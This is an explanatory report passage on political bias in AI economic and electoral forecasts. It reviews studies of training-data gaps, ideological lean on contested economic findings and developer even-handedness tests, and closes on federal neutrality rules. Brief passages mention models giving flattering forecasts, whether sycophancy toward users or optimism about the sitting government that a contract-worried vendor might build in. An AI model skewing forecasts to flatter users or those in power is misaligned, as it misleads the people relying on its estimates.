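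### Gaps caused by missing news

Some differences in predictions come from information missing from a model's training data. The best evidence for this concerns companies rather than parties. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked the American model ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each model predicted the share price and earnings per share on December 31, 2024, about six months after its stated training cutoff.

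ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek, the opposite of what national loyalty would have produced. Its share-price predictions were 2.4 yuan higher on average, or about 12.5 percent of the average actual price. Its earnings predictions were 0.40 yuan per share higher, or 68 percent of average actual earnings. ChatGPT was also less accurate, with a typical error 12.3 percent larger than DeepSeek's for prices and 67.8 percent larger for earnings.

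This is probably because US media had missed most of the bad news. Over two years, the average company in the sample appeared in about 27 articles in the Chinese press and fewer than two in the American. ChatGPT was most optimistic about companies whose negative coverage was mostly Chinese, and it was the more pessimistic model about companies whose positive coverage was mostly Chinese.

Cao and colleagues then gave both models summaries of the Chinese news about each company. The gap between the models' forecasts was no longer statistically significant, mainly because ChatGPT's forecasts fell while DeepSeek's barely changed. The forecasts also did not differ significantly for US companies, which were presumably well covered in both models' training data, or for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. The last result suggests that the names alone did not cause the optimism.

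Both models were released after the date they were predicting, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and ChatGPT 4.1 in April, so the test is valid only if the developers' stated training cutoffs are correct. If share prices from that date were in the training data, they would have made the forecasts more alike, so they are unlikely to have caused the gap between them.

A model could acquire a party gap in the same way. If its training text covers one party's failures more thoroughly than the other's, its forecasts will be too optimistic about the party whose failures got less coverage, even if nobody intended that. The direction of the gap would be hard to guess and could differ between countries and languages. More complete information would then correct the gap better than instructions to be neutral.

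No study seems to have sorted AI forecasts on US political questions by which party the outcome favored. The closest substitute, *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini on 111 prediction markets about the war in Ukraine, where people bet on questions such as whether Russia would capture a given city by a given date.

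On the 65 questions about territory, the models put the probability of Russian success an average of 2.0 points above the market price when given only a description of the market and its prices. Adding English-language news and other English material, such as traders' comments, raised the gap to 3.4 points. The market price was about 3.5 points too high compared with what happened, so the models' real error was probably larger than these gaps. When the added material moved a prediction toward Russian capture, the move was wrong 64 to 72 percent of the time.

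Adding reports from Ukrainian military sources reduced the lean in all three models, but didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate. In the models' written reasoning, Russia was the subject of two to four times as many verbs of attack as Ukraine. Phrases like "if Russia succeeds" appeared there 60 times, with no equivalent for Ukraine.

Khandoga and colleagues estimate that this lean accounted for only 2 to 9 percent of the models' total squared error, so it would barely have affected their accuracy scores. Only three of the 65 territorial questions ended in a Russian capture, so the study provides much more evidence about false alarms than about how the models would have done if Russia had been winning.

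## Do language models misjudge policies in one political direction?

Predictions about past policies are easier to check than forecasts of the economy under a candidate who lost, because economists have measured the effects of thousands of policies. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, a study from April 2026, tested 20 language models against these measurements. Most were more accurate when the evidence favored government intervention than when it favored free markets. However, a model with no political lean could show much of the same difference.

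### Questions on which two economic views disagree

The questions come from *EconCausal*, an earlier project by the same team (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers that later appeared in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause (such as a higher minimum wage), an outcome (such as employment), a description of the setting, and the sign of the effect (positive, negative, none or mixed). GPT-5 mini read each paper three times, and the researchers kept only findings that turned up in at least two readings. Three other models then graded the findings, and the researchers discarded 27 percent. Three economics professors, two of them members of the team, checked a sample and approved 87 percent of the surviving findings in it.

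The researchers in the 2026 study looked for contested causal questions, on which pro-government and pro-market economists would expect different answers. They asked four models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, which sign each side would predict for the effect, and took a majority vote. Most findings were not contested. For example, both sides expect an oil price shock to raise inflation. But a pro-market economist would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while a pro-government economist might expect employment not to fall because workers have more to spend.

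The pro-government and pro-market views differed on 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. The published result matched the pro-government view in 507 cases and the pro-market view in 371. It matched neither in the other 178, so the researchers left those out of the comparison.

The 20 models then received the cause, the outcome and the setting, and had to predict the sign. The researchers measured political direction in two ways. The *accuracy gap* is the share of correct answers when the evidence supports the pro-government view, minus the share when it supports the pro-market view. The *directional error score* uses only the wrong answers:

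$$B=100\times\frac{E_{gov}-E_{mkt}}{E_{total}}.$$

Here $E_{gov}$ is the number of errors in which the model's prediction matched the pro-government expectation, $E_{mkt}$ is the number in which it matched the pro-market expectation, and $E_{total}$ is the total number of errors, including wrong answers of "none" or "mixed."

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It correctly answers 45 of the 60 where the evidence supports the pro-government view (75 percent) and 24 of the 40 where the evidence supports the pro-market view (60 percent), so the accuracy gap is 15 percentage points. If 12 of its 31 errors lean toward the pro-government view, 10 lean toward the pro-market view and 9 are "none" or "mixed," the error score is $100\times(12-10)/31$, or about 6.5. The accuracy gap is large even though the errors are almost balanced.

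### Results for 20 models

Every model did worse on contested questions. Closed models, which only their developers can run, averaged 60.8 percent on them and 74.5 percent on the rest. Open models, which anyone can download, averaged 51.7 percent on contested questions and 63.8 percent on the rest.

The accuracy gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models, and the error score for 15. The table shows the averages and some individual models. (The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

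| | Accuracy when evidence favors intervention (%) | Accuracy when evidence favors markets (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5 | 64.1 | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1 | 51.9 | +14.2 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5 | 55.3 | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 | −7.3 |
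| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 | −10.2 |

Only Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap in favor of markets, and all three were among the newest models in the study. With 507 questions on one side and 371 on the other, the standard error of a single model's gap is about 3 points, so none of these three gaps is distinguishable from zero. They are good evidence that a recent model need not have a large gap in favor of intervention, but weak evidence that any of the three leans toward markets. GPT-5.2, which was also recent, had a gap of about 10 points in favor of intervention.

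The gap also varied greatly by field. It averaged 20.2 points in healthcare and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade, which had just 38 questions. This variation makes it hard to infer a party lean from the result. Tariffs are a government intervention, and their leading supporter in the United States has been a Republican president. A model that overrated every kind of intervention could be too optimistic about both Democratic health policy and Republican trade policy.

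The test also measures only the sign of an effect, not its size. A model can correctly predict that a tax cut will raise investment and still overestimate the increase threefold. An accuracy gap of 8.5 points therefore can't be converted into percentage points of growth.

### What the checks rule out

Most of the gap remained after the researchers accounted for the possibility that the market-favoring questions were harder. They had GPT-5 mini rate every question's difficulty from 1 to 5, then compared 352 questions of each kind, matched by field and difficulty. The average gap across all 20 models fell from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the number of models with a positive gap stayed at 17.

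The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers tested 16 of the models with five other versions of the prompt, including ones that changed the order of the possible answers. The average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones.

Another possible explanation is that models predict some signs better than others. Lee and colleagues found that models correctly predicted 78 percent of positive effects and 64 percent of negative ones, but only 19 percent of cases where the study had found no significant effect. If results that favor intervention were positive more often, a model that was merely better at predicting increases would look politically biased. Allowing for the sign of the result reduced the estimated advantage by about a tenth, and the odds of a correct answer were still 1.5 times as high when the evidence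 favored intervention.

The researchers also tried to correct the gap by adding one published finding to the prompt as an example. When the evidence and the example both favored markets, models gave the pro-market answer 4.6 points less often than without an example, although the example should have helped. One reason may be that models copy examples too readily. When Lee and colleagues showed them a related finding whose sign differed from the correct answer, accuracy fell from 56 to 44 percent.

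But the comparison with and without examples is unreliable because it used different questions. Suitable examples existed for only some of the contested questions, and on those the accuracy gap was close to zero with either kind of example. With a market-favoring example, closed models averaged 63.5 percent accuracy when the evidence favored intervention and 66.5 percent when it favored markets. The published no-example results cover all 878 questions, so we can't tell whether the examples removed the gap or these questions never had much of one. The results don't rule out that examples can help.

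### Guessing from the base rate

The evidence supported the pro-government view on 57.7 percent of the 878 questions. When the models' answer matched one of the two views, it matched the pro-government one at almost the same rate, 59.5 percent. This matters because a forecaster can have a large accuracy gap just by knowing which side is usually right.

A model could have no information about any particular question except that, in economics papers, the pro-government view is right 57.7 percent of the time. If it guessed the pro-government view that often, it would be right on 57.7 percent of the questions where the evidence favors intervention and 42.3 percent of those where the evidence favors markets, an accuracy gap of about 15 points. It would make about 214 errors in each direction, so its error score would be zero.

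A more realistic model knows some answers and guesses the rest. If it knows a share $k$ of them, the expected gap in percentage points is

$$(1-k)\times15.5.$$

Such a model would match the closed models' overall accuracy of 69 percent if it had learned about 36 percent of the answers. Its gap would then be about 10 points, compared with the 8.5 measured for the closed models. It would match the open models' 60 percent if it had learned about 18 percent of the answers, and its gap would then be about 13 points, compared with the measured 14.2. The expected gaps would be smaller if the calculation included wrong answers of "none" and "mixed." Still, a model that leaned no further toward intervention than the published evidence could have much of the gap that the study found.

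Matching the questions by difficulty does not solve this problem. It gave the two sides equal numbers of questions, but a model would still guess in the proportion it had learned. In the matched sample, 18 models' errors leaned toward intervention, up from 15 before matching. We would expect this if models had learned that the pro-government view is right more than half the time.

The error score is better evidence of a lean, but it isn't proof either. The prompt asked for the most likely sign, so a forecaster who knew only the base rate should have given the pro-government answer every time, and all its errors would have leaned the same way. Asking for probabilities would have distinguished a forecaster who thinks the pro-government view is 58 percent likely to be right from one who is certain of it.

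### Where the 57.7 percent comes from

The base rate could itself be misleading, because journals choose which papers to publish and economists choose which policies to study. If studies that find a program worked are easier to publish than studies that find no effect, the published record will make intervention look more successful than it is. A model trained on that record would also overestimate the success of intervention, and the benchmark couldn't detect the error because its answer key comes from the same record. The bias could also run the other way, for example if economists find it more interesting to show that a popular policy backfired.

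The labels are another weak point. Models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families labeled which result each view would expect, and models from the same four families then took the test. If a labeling model attributes a prediction to the pro-government view because it rates the prediction as plausible, a similar model taking the test will also rate it as plausible, and its answers will match the pro-government label more often than they should. The labeling models' input excluded the results but included each paper's title, which sometimes reveals the result.

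Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the labels. One accepted 94 percent of them and the other 98 percent, so glaring mistakes are unlikely. But the professors were shown the models' labels, and agreeing with a reasonable label is easier than coming up with it independently. A stronger test would be to ask liberal and conservative economists for their own expectations without showing them the models' labels.

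The possibility that models remember the papers is a smaller concern. Lee and colleagues asked models to identify the paper behind a question. Closed models could do so for 23 percent of a sample, but recognizing the paper was not reliably related to answering correctly. Nobody has reported whether human economists have an accuracy gap on the contested questions. A similar gap among economists would suggest that the gap comes from the evidence they share with models.

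A different benchmark points in the opposite direction. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) gave 15 models 885 statements about economics on which a panel of leading economists had already voted. After allowing for the content of the questions, 13 of the models agreed significantly more with the panel's market-oriented economists than with its interventionist ones. The two results don't contradict each other, since this benchmark measures agreement with economists and the other measures accuracy against published findings. But this result makes it hard to describe language models as simply pro-government on economics.

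### Where in training a lean could arise

Comparing a model before and after its later training helps to locate the source of the gap. A *base model* has been through pretraining only. *Instruction tuning* then teaches it to follow requests and answer questions. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* includes this comparison for two open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba:

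| | Accuracy gap, base | Accuracy gap, tuned | Error score, base | Error score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +11.5 | +16.4 | −2.0 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +9.9 | +20.3 | +1.9 | +16.9 |

The base models already showed the accuracy gap, and the researchers infer that part of the lean may come from pretraining. The error scores suggest that it comes from tuning instead. The base models' errors were nearly balanced, as they would be if the models had guessed in line with the published record, and errors leaned clearly toward intervention only after tuning. Neither explanation is secure, because the evidence comes from two fairly small models from one developer. Other developers' methods seem to have different effects, since the newest Claude and Gemini models had low or negative scores.

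Language models appear to be trained on more left-leaning than right-leaning text, both in pretraining and in later training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open model families and used AI to classify the documents. Most had no political slant. For every right-leaning document, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning ones in the pretraining data, and 4.5 and 6.3 in two collections used for later training. The researchers also measured the models' positions on eight policy issues. Across model and dataset pairs, these positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in the training text, and most base models already leaned the same way as the tuned ones.

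A correlation across eight issues can't show that the training text caused the models' positions. All the datasets leaned in similar directions, so they don't show what positions a model trained on different text would have produced. A model's opinions about policy are also a poor guide to its forecasts.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to be truthful moves it to the left. They worked with *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score higher. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, after removing the small amount of political content. Each model then scored thousands of pairs of opposing political statements. Eleven of the 12 models gave the left-leaning statements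 higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The cause of this lean is unknown. One possible explanation is that true statements share some feature of style with left-leaning ones. But a simple word-counting model, which could pick up only such features, leaned in a similar way on only one of the four collections.

The left lean also varied by subject. It was strong on labor unions, but the reward models scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation, and the truth-trained ones scored the two sides almost equally on healthcare. Yet the accuracy gap on contested causal questions was largest on healthcare. If truthfulness training had caused that gap, we would expect the lean and the gap to match more closely across subjects. The reward models were also small and old, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements.

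### Must an aligned model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a left lean is unavoidable and that trying to remove it would be a mistake. Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest. Hagendorff writes that avoiding harm means opposing discrimination and caring about fairness, which are mainly progressive concerns, and that honesty means accepting the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which the far right rejects more often. On this account, giving equal weight to false claims would make a model look more neutral but less honest in its answers.

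The argument about honesty is persuasive where one side denies well-established facts, but much less so in economics. If a published study finds that a regulation reduced employment, an honest model should predict that as readily as the opposite result. A model that is less accurate whenever the evidence favors markets falls short of honesty, so alignment can't justify its errors. A commitment to avoiding harm also doesn't determine how a minimum wage affects hiring.

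Hagendorff also attributes political lean to the training that follows pretraining and not to the base models. The results of Ceron and colleagues make that doubtful, at least for political opinions. "Inevitable" is too strong even on Hagendorff's own account. He notes that conservatives place more value on loyalty, authority and tradition, and that developers have left these values out of their guidelines. Another developer could choose to include them. On economic questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no measurable accuracy gap in favor of intervention, even after extensive alignment training.

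### What models value in a policy

A model can also favor one side's policies even if its predictions are unbiased, because it puts more weight on some outcomes than others. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) tried to measure these preferences with a *conjoint experiment*, which varies several features of a proposal at once to estimate how much each affects the decision.

The prompt told the model that it was, for example, the finance minister of "Country X" and had to decide on a fiscal stimulus. It listed staff projections for growth, unemployment, inflation, inequality, public debt, pollution and financial stability, each set to a higher or lower value. The model then rated the proposal from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). Seven outcomes with two values each make 128 combinations. Chupilkin used all of them for five kinds of policy and ran each 100 times, which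 gave 64,000 ratings from GPT-4o mini. These are the average effects:

| Change in the projection | Effect on the rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More pollution and carbon emissions | −14.5 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk of bank stress | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher growth | +2.9 |

Four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated the stimulus proposal, and unemployment had the largest effect on each model's ratings. The role a model played also affected its ratings. When GPT-4o mini played a central bank governor, higher inflation lowered a proposal's rating by 12.9 points, instead of 5.9 under the stimulus scenario.

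Chupilkin concluded that the models lean left because they care most about unemployment, inequality and the environment, and least about growth. But the effects are hard to compare because the changes are of different sizes. If a model's rating moves by $w_k$ for each unit of outcome $k$, and the experiment changes that outcome by $\Delta_k$ units, the measured effect is

$$\beta_k=w_k\,\Delta_k.$$

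A large effect can therefore mean either that the model gives the outcome a lot of weight or that the change in the outcome was large. "Higher" inflation was 5 percent instead of 2, a difference of three percentage points, while "higher" growth added 2 points to the forecast instead of 0.5, a difference of 1.5. Each percentage point of inflation lowered the rating by about 2.4 points, and each percentage point of growth raised it by about 2.0, so the model weighted them almost equally. Inequality changed by four points on the Gini scale, which usually takes a country many years. Pollution had no number, so its effect can't be compared in this way. Even the "lower" growth projection was better than the existing forecast, while the bad values for other outcomes included a rise in bank stress.

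In the revised version of December 2025, Chupilkin reached a different conclusion about growth. He reported that most of the models he tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strongly favored high growth, low unemployment and low inequality, and gave less weight to inflation and public debt. A ranking that can change this much between the two versions is a poor basis for calling a model left-wing, although both found a preference for low unemployment and low inequality.

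The experiment also did not measure the models' forecasts, because the prompt supplied them. Two finance ministers can agree that a stimulus will lower unemployment by one point and raise inflation by two, and still vote differently. In ordinary conversation, a user is more likely to ask which party's plan would be "better for the economy," so the model has to both predict the outcomes and decide how much each one matters. It could accurately predict lower unemployment and higher inflation under one party, and recommend that party because it gives more weight to jobs.

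## What would an AI have to do to forecast without political bias?

An unbiased AI forecaster would ignore a party's name when it adds no information, use whatever the name reveals about future policy, and be as accurate about left-wing policies as about right-wing ones. No single technique does all three. Some remedies remove real differences between the parties along with the bias, and corrections based on past errors need more data than presidential elections can provide.

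### Replacing party names with policies

The simplest remedy is to describe the party's policies in the question without naming the party. This should remove any effect of the party's name, such as the gap between the earlier model's forecasts of 3.0 and 2.8 percent for the same program, unless the model infers the party from the policies.

Leaving out the party's name doesn't correct a model that misjudges the policies themselves. It also discards any information the name gives about which promises will become law. A forecaster can keep that information by splitting the question in two. For the broad tariff that party B promised in the earlier example, the forecaster would name the party and ask the model how likely the tariff is to take effect if B wins. In a new conversation, the forecaster would ask how such a tariff would affect growth, without naming a party. If the answers are 50 percent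 and −0.6 percentage points, multiplying them again lowers the growth forecast for B by 0.3 points.

Publishing both numbers makes the forecast easier to check. A reader who thinks the tariff has an 80 percent chance can multiply that by 0.6 points and get 0.48 instead of 0.3. Economists can compare the 0.6-point estimate with studies of past tariffs, even if B loses.

However, a forecast based on announced policies leaves out other things a government does, such as appointing central bankers and responding to crises. Readers also can't assume that the listed policies produced the number, since the models' explanations in the fake date tests often didn't reveal what had influenced their forecasts. An auditor can check by telling the model that the tariff will not take effect and seeing whether the forecast rises by about 0.3 points.

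### Averaging over party names

A developer could also ask the question once for each party and publish the average. This guarantees a swap gap of zero, but it also erases any real difference between the parties. The earlier model forecast 3.0 percent under party A and 2.0 percent under party B when the true figures were 3.0 and 2.5, a regime bias of 0.5 points toward A. Averaging gives 2.5 percent for both parties, which is half a point too low for A and correct for B, so the regime bias is still 0.5 points but now favors B.

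Averaging works better when the policies stay the same and only the label changes. The model that forecast 3.0 and 2.8 percent for A's program forecast 2.4 and 2.0 percent for B's. The averages are 2.9 and 2.2 percent, so the gap between the parties shrinks from 1.0 to 0.7 points. The remaining gap is the difference the model predicts between the two programs, which may be right or wrong. Averaging would still remove too much if consumers or businesses really did react to the party in office.

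### Starting from base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Good human forecasters often start from one and then adjust for what is different this time. The starting point for a party forecast depends on which cases count as similar. A model that uses all recent years starts from the same growth rate for both parties, while one that uses only years under presidents of the same party starts from a gap of about 1.8 points, about half of which looks like luck. Telling a model to use base rates could therefore make a 0.4-point party gap more than four times as large.

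Such instructions also seem to have little effect on accuracy. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 questions about December 2024. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and two prompts about the frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011 and 0.014. Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts.

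Warnings against overconfidence and anchoring made almost no difference, and a prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning made the score significantly worse, by 0.030. The tests did not concern politics, and newer models may respond differently, but the results give little reason to expect an instruction such as "avoid political bias" to help much. Adding a published finding to the prompt also did not reliably correct models' lean on contested causal questions.

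### Training and correcting with outcomes

Developers can train a model on questions with known outcomes and reward accurate forecasts. The reward should come from a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state what they really believe. The Brier score is one example. If a forecaster believes that a recession has probability $p$ but states $q$, the expected score is

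$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, and a worse score of 0.22 for stating 20 percent to flatter the government. Training on human ratings offers no such protection, because raters may prefer the flattering answer.

A small political bias adds little to a model's average squared error, so training could easily leave it in place. If the errors in its growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average squared error is about 4. Being 0.2 points too optimistic under one party and 0.2 points too pessimistic under the other adds only 0.04, or 1 percent.

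The outcomes also come only from governments that held office. If every training question comes from one presidency, a model can learn to forecast well under that president without learning what to expect under the other party. Older questions would cover more presidents, but their answers may already be in the model's training data.

Another option is to take a finished model's average past error under each party and subtract it from new forecasts made under that party. This would help a forecaster who always gives the same chance of contraction even though contractions are more common under one party. But there are few presidencies from which to estimate the error, so the correction can do more harm than the bias. At the start of Republican presidential terms, the Philadelphia Fed's panel overestimated growth by an average of 2.2 points, largely because of a few recessions. Subtracting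 that average from the next such forecast would turn a prediction of 2.4 percent growth into 0.2 percent.

A more cautious developer would correct for only part of the measured bias, using the same formula that shrinks the historical growth gap. The panel's measured regime bias was 2.6 points toward Republicans, based on four Democratic and seven Republican terms. If errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of that estimate is $2\sqrt{1/4+1/7}\approx1.25$ points. A developer who expected the true bias to be within about half a point of zero ($\tau=0.5$) would then correct the party gap by only 0.36 points.

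### Checking that forecasts fit together

A *consistency check* asks a forecaster several related questions and tests whether the answers can all be right. It needs no outcomes, so a developer can run it on forecasts for years that are still far away. Suppose a model gives a Democrat a probability $w$ of winning the next presidential election. If we ignore other parties, its growth forecast with no winner specified must be the weighted average of its two conditional forecasts:

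$$\hat y=w\,\hat y_{Dem}+(1-w)\,\hat y_{Rep}.$$

If a model forecasts 2.4 percent growth under a Democrat and 2.0 percent under a Republican, and gives the Democrat a 55 percent chance of winning, its unconditional forecast should be $0.55\times2.4+0.45\times2.0=2.22$ percent. If it forecasts 2.6 percent instead, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, because no election odds could make the average higher than both numbers. The mismatch may arise because naming any president lowers the model's forecasts.

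A biased forecaster can still be consistent. Suppose the Democrat has a 55 percent chance of winning, and growth would truly be 2.0 percent under the Democrat and 2.4 percent under the Republican. A model that forecasts 2.4 percent under the Democrat, 2.0 percent under the Republican and 2.22 percent unconditionally is consistent, but its regime bias is 0.8 points toward Democrats. Its unconditional forecast is also close to the correct figure of 2.18 percent. If $w$ is the probability of a Democratic win, then for a bias of any size $b$, adding $(1-w)b$ to the Democratic forecast and subtracting $wb$ from the Republican one leaves the weighted average unchanged.

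In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of consistency check on probability forecasts by models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. For example, if a model gives each of two parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, because only one party can win.

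More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. For some checks, including ones on conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9. But adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent improved their results only on the checks used in the adjustment and did not make them more accurate. Consistency therefore seems more useful for identifying good forecasters than for improving them.

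### How many outcomes a test of bias needs

Only outcomes can reveal a bias that passes every consistency check, and they accumulate very slowly. Suppose an AI's quarterly growth forecasts have errors with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points, and its regime bias $\delta$ is 0.4 points, about the size of the partisan gap among American economists. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs

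$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times7.84\times4}{0.16}=392$$

independent observations for each party. (The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection.) That is 98 years of quarters under each party, or 196 years in total. The real requirement is even longer, because neighboring quarters often share the same boom or recession.

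Larger biases take much less data to detect. If Grok's entire 1.2-point gap between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump were bias, about 44 quarters (11 years) under each party would be enough to detect it.

Researchers can save time by pooling many questions, such as forecasts of inflation, employment and wages in the same quarter, after putting the errors on a common scale. The gain depends on how closely the errors are related. If the errors on $m$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the questions are worth about

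$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions are worth about three, which cuts the 98 years to about 33. Adding more questions hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

Data from other countries may help more, since countries change governments at different times and don't always have recessions together. But a model that is too optimistic about US Democrats isn't necessarily too optimistic about Britain's Labour Party. Pooling data across countries tests for a general lean to the left or right, and could miss a bias specific to one country's parties.

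Comparing two forecasters on the same outcomes can save even more time, because a surprise such as a pandemic affects both forecasters' errors and mostly cancels out. If each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is 0.95, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2(1-0.95)}\approx0.63$ points. The researcher then needs about 39 quarters, or roughly ten years, under each party.

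However, this comparison measures only the difference between the two forecasters' biases. An AI that shared the human panel's bias would look unbiased. A developer could instead compare a model's forecasts with and without the party's name in the prompt. If the forecasts that include the name are more accurate over several changes of government, the name probably adds useful information.

### What developers test

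AI developers test for political bias mostly by comparing written answers rather than forecasts. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair made similar requests from opposing political perspectives, such as for an essay on Democratic or Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model helped both sides equally well, acknowledged opposing views and avoided refusing.

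On the main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The choice of judge made some difference. As judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs and disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

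Newer models score higher. Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is largely automated, ran its own test on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and an outside AI judge rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to distinguish a model that is even-handed 99 percent of the time from one that is even-handed 94 percent of the time.

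OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests something closer to sycophancy. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. An AI judge penalized answers that dismissed the user's view, amplified it, expressed a political opinion as the model's own, covered only one side, or refused without good reason. GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses had nothing to do with politics.

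Neither test scores numerical forecasts. A model could predict 2.4 percent growth under a Democrat and 2.0 percent under a Republican, explain both numbers equally well, and get a perfect score for even-handedness. Training for these tests might make forecasts worse. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. On a contested causal question, the easiest way to do that is to answer somewhere in the middle, even though the evidence often favors one side.

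These tests can also miss differences between users, because they don't cover a model's memory of earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts the same election questions with memory on and off. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary.

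### Federal rules on unbiased AI

An executive order that Donald Trump signed in July 2025 requires the language models the US government buys to be politically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells federal agencies how to carry out the order. Models must be "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking," which includes admitting uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules, and the instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

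Agencies may ask sellers for the results of bias tests, and the budget office gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires sellers to test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and to check every year that the system still complies. A seller that fails to correct a violation can lose payment or the contract.

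The rules are still changing. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, dropped most of this language from its contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that sellers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, while the government may run its own tests for bias and truthfulness. The same month, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the White House principles is mandatory and gave them model contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

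Neither the budget office's instructions nor the Energy Department's clause mentions forecasts, and both would be awkward to apply to them. The budget office forbids only intentional partisan judgments, so a bias that a model picked up from its training text might not count. The Energy Department's clause also covers unintentional bias, since it forbids systems that "systematically favor or disfavor any political party." But an accurate forecast can disfavor a party. If good evidence shows that one party's tariff would slow growth, a model can't be truthful about the tariff and equally favorable to each party.

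The government buys AI models, and the party in power both decides whether a model is neutral and benefits from optimistic forecasts of its own record. A seller worried about losing a contract might make its model's forecasts more optimistic about the economy under the current president. Publishing the test questions and having outsiders score the answers would make it harder to skew a model this way.

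### Equal treatment, perceived neutrality and accuracy

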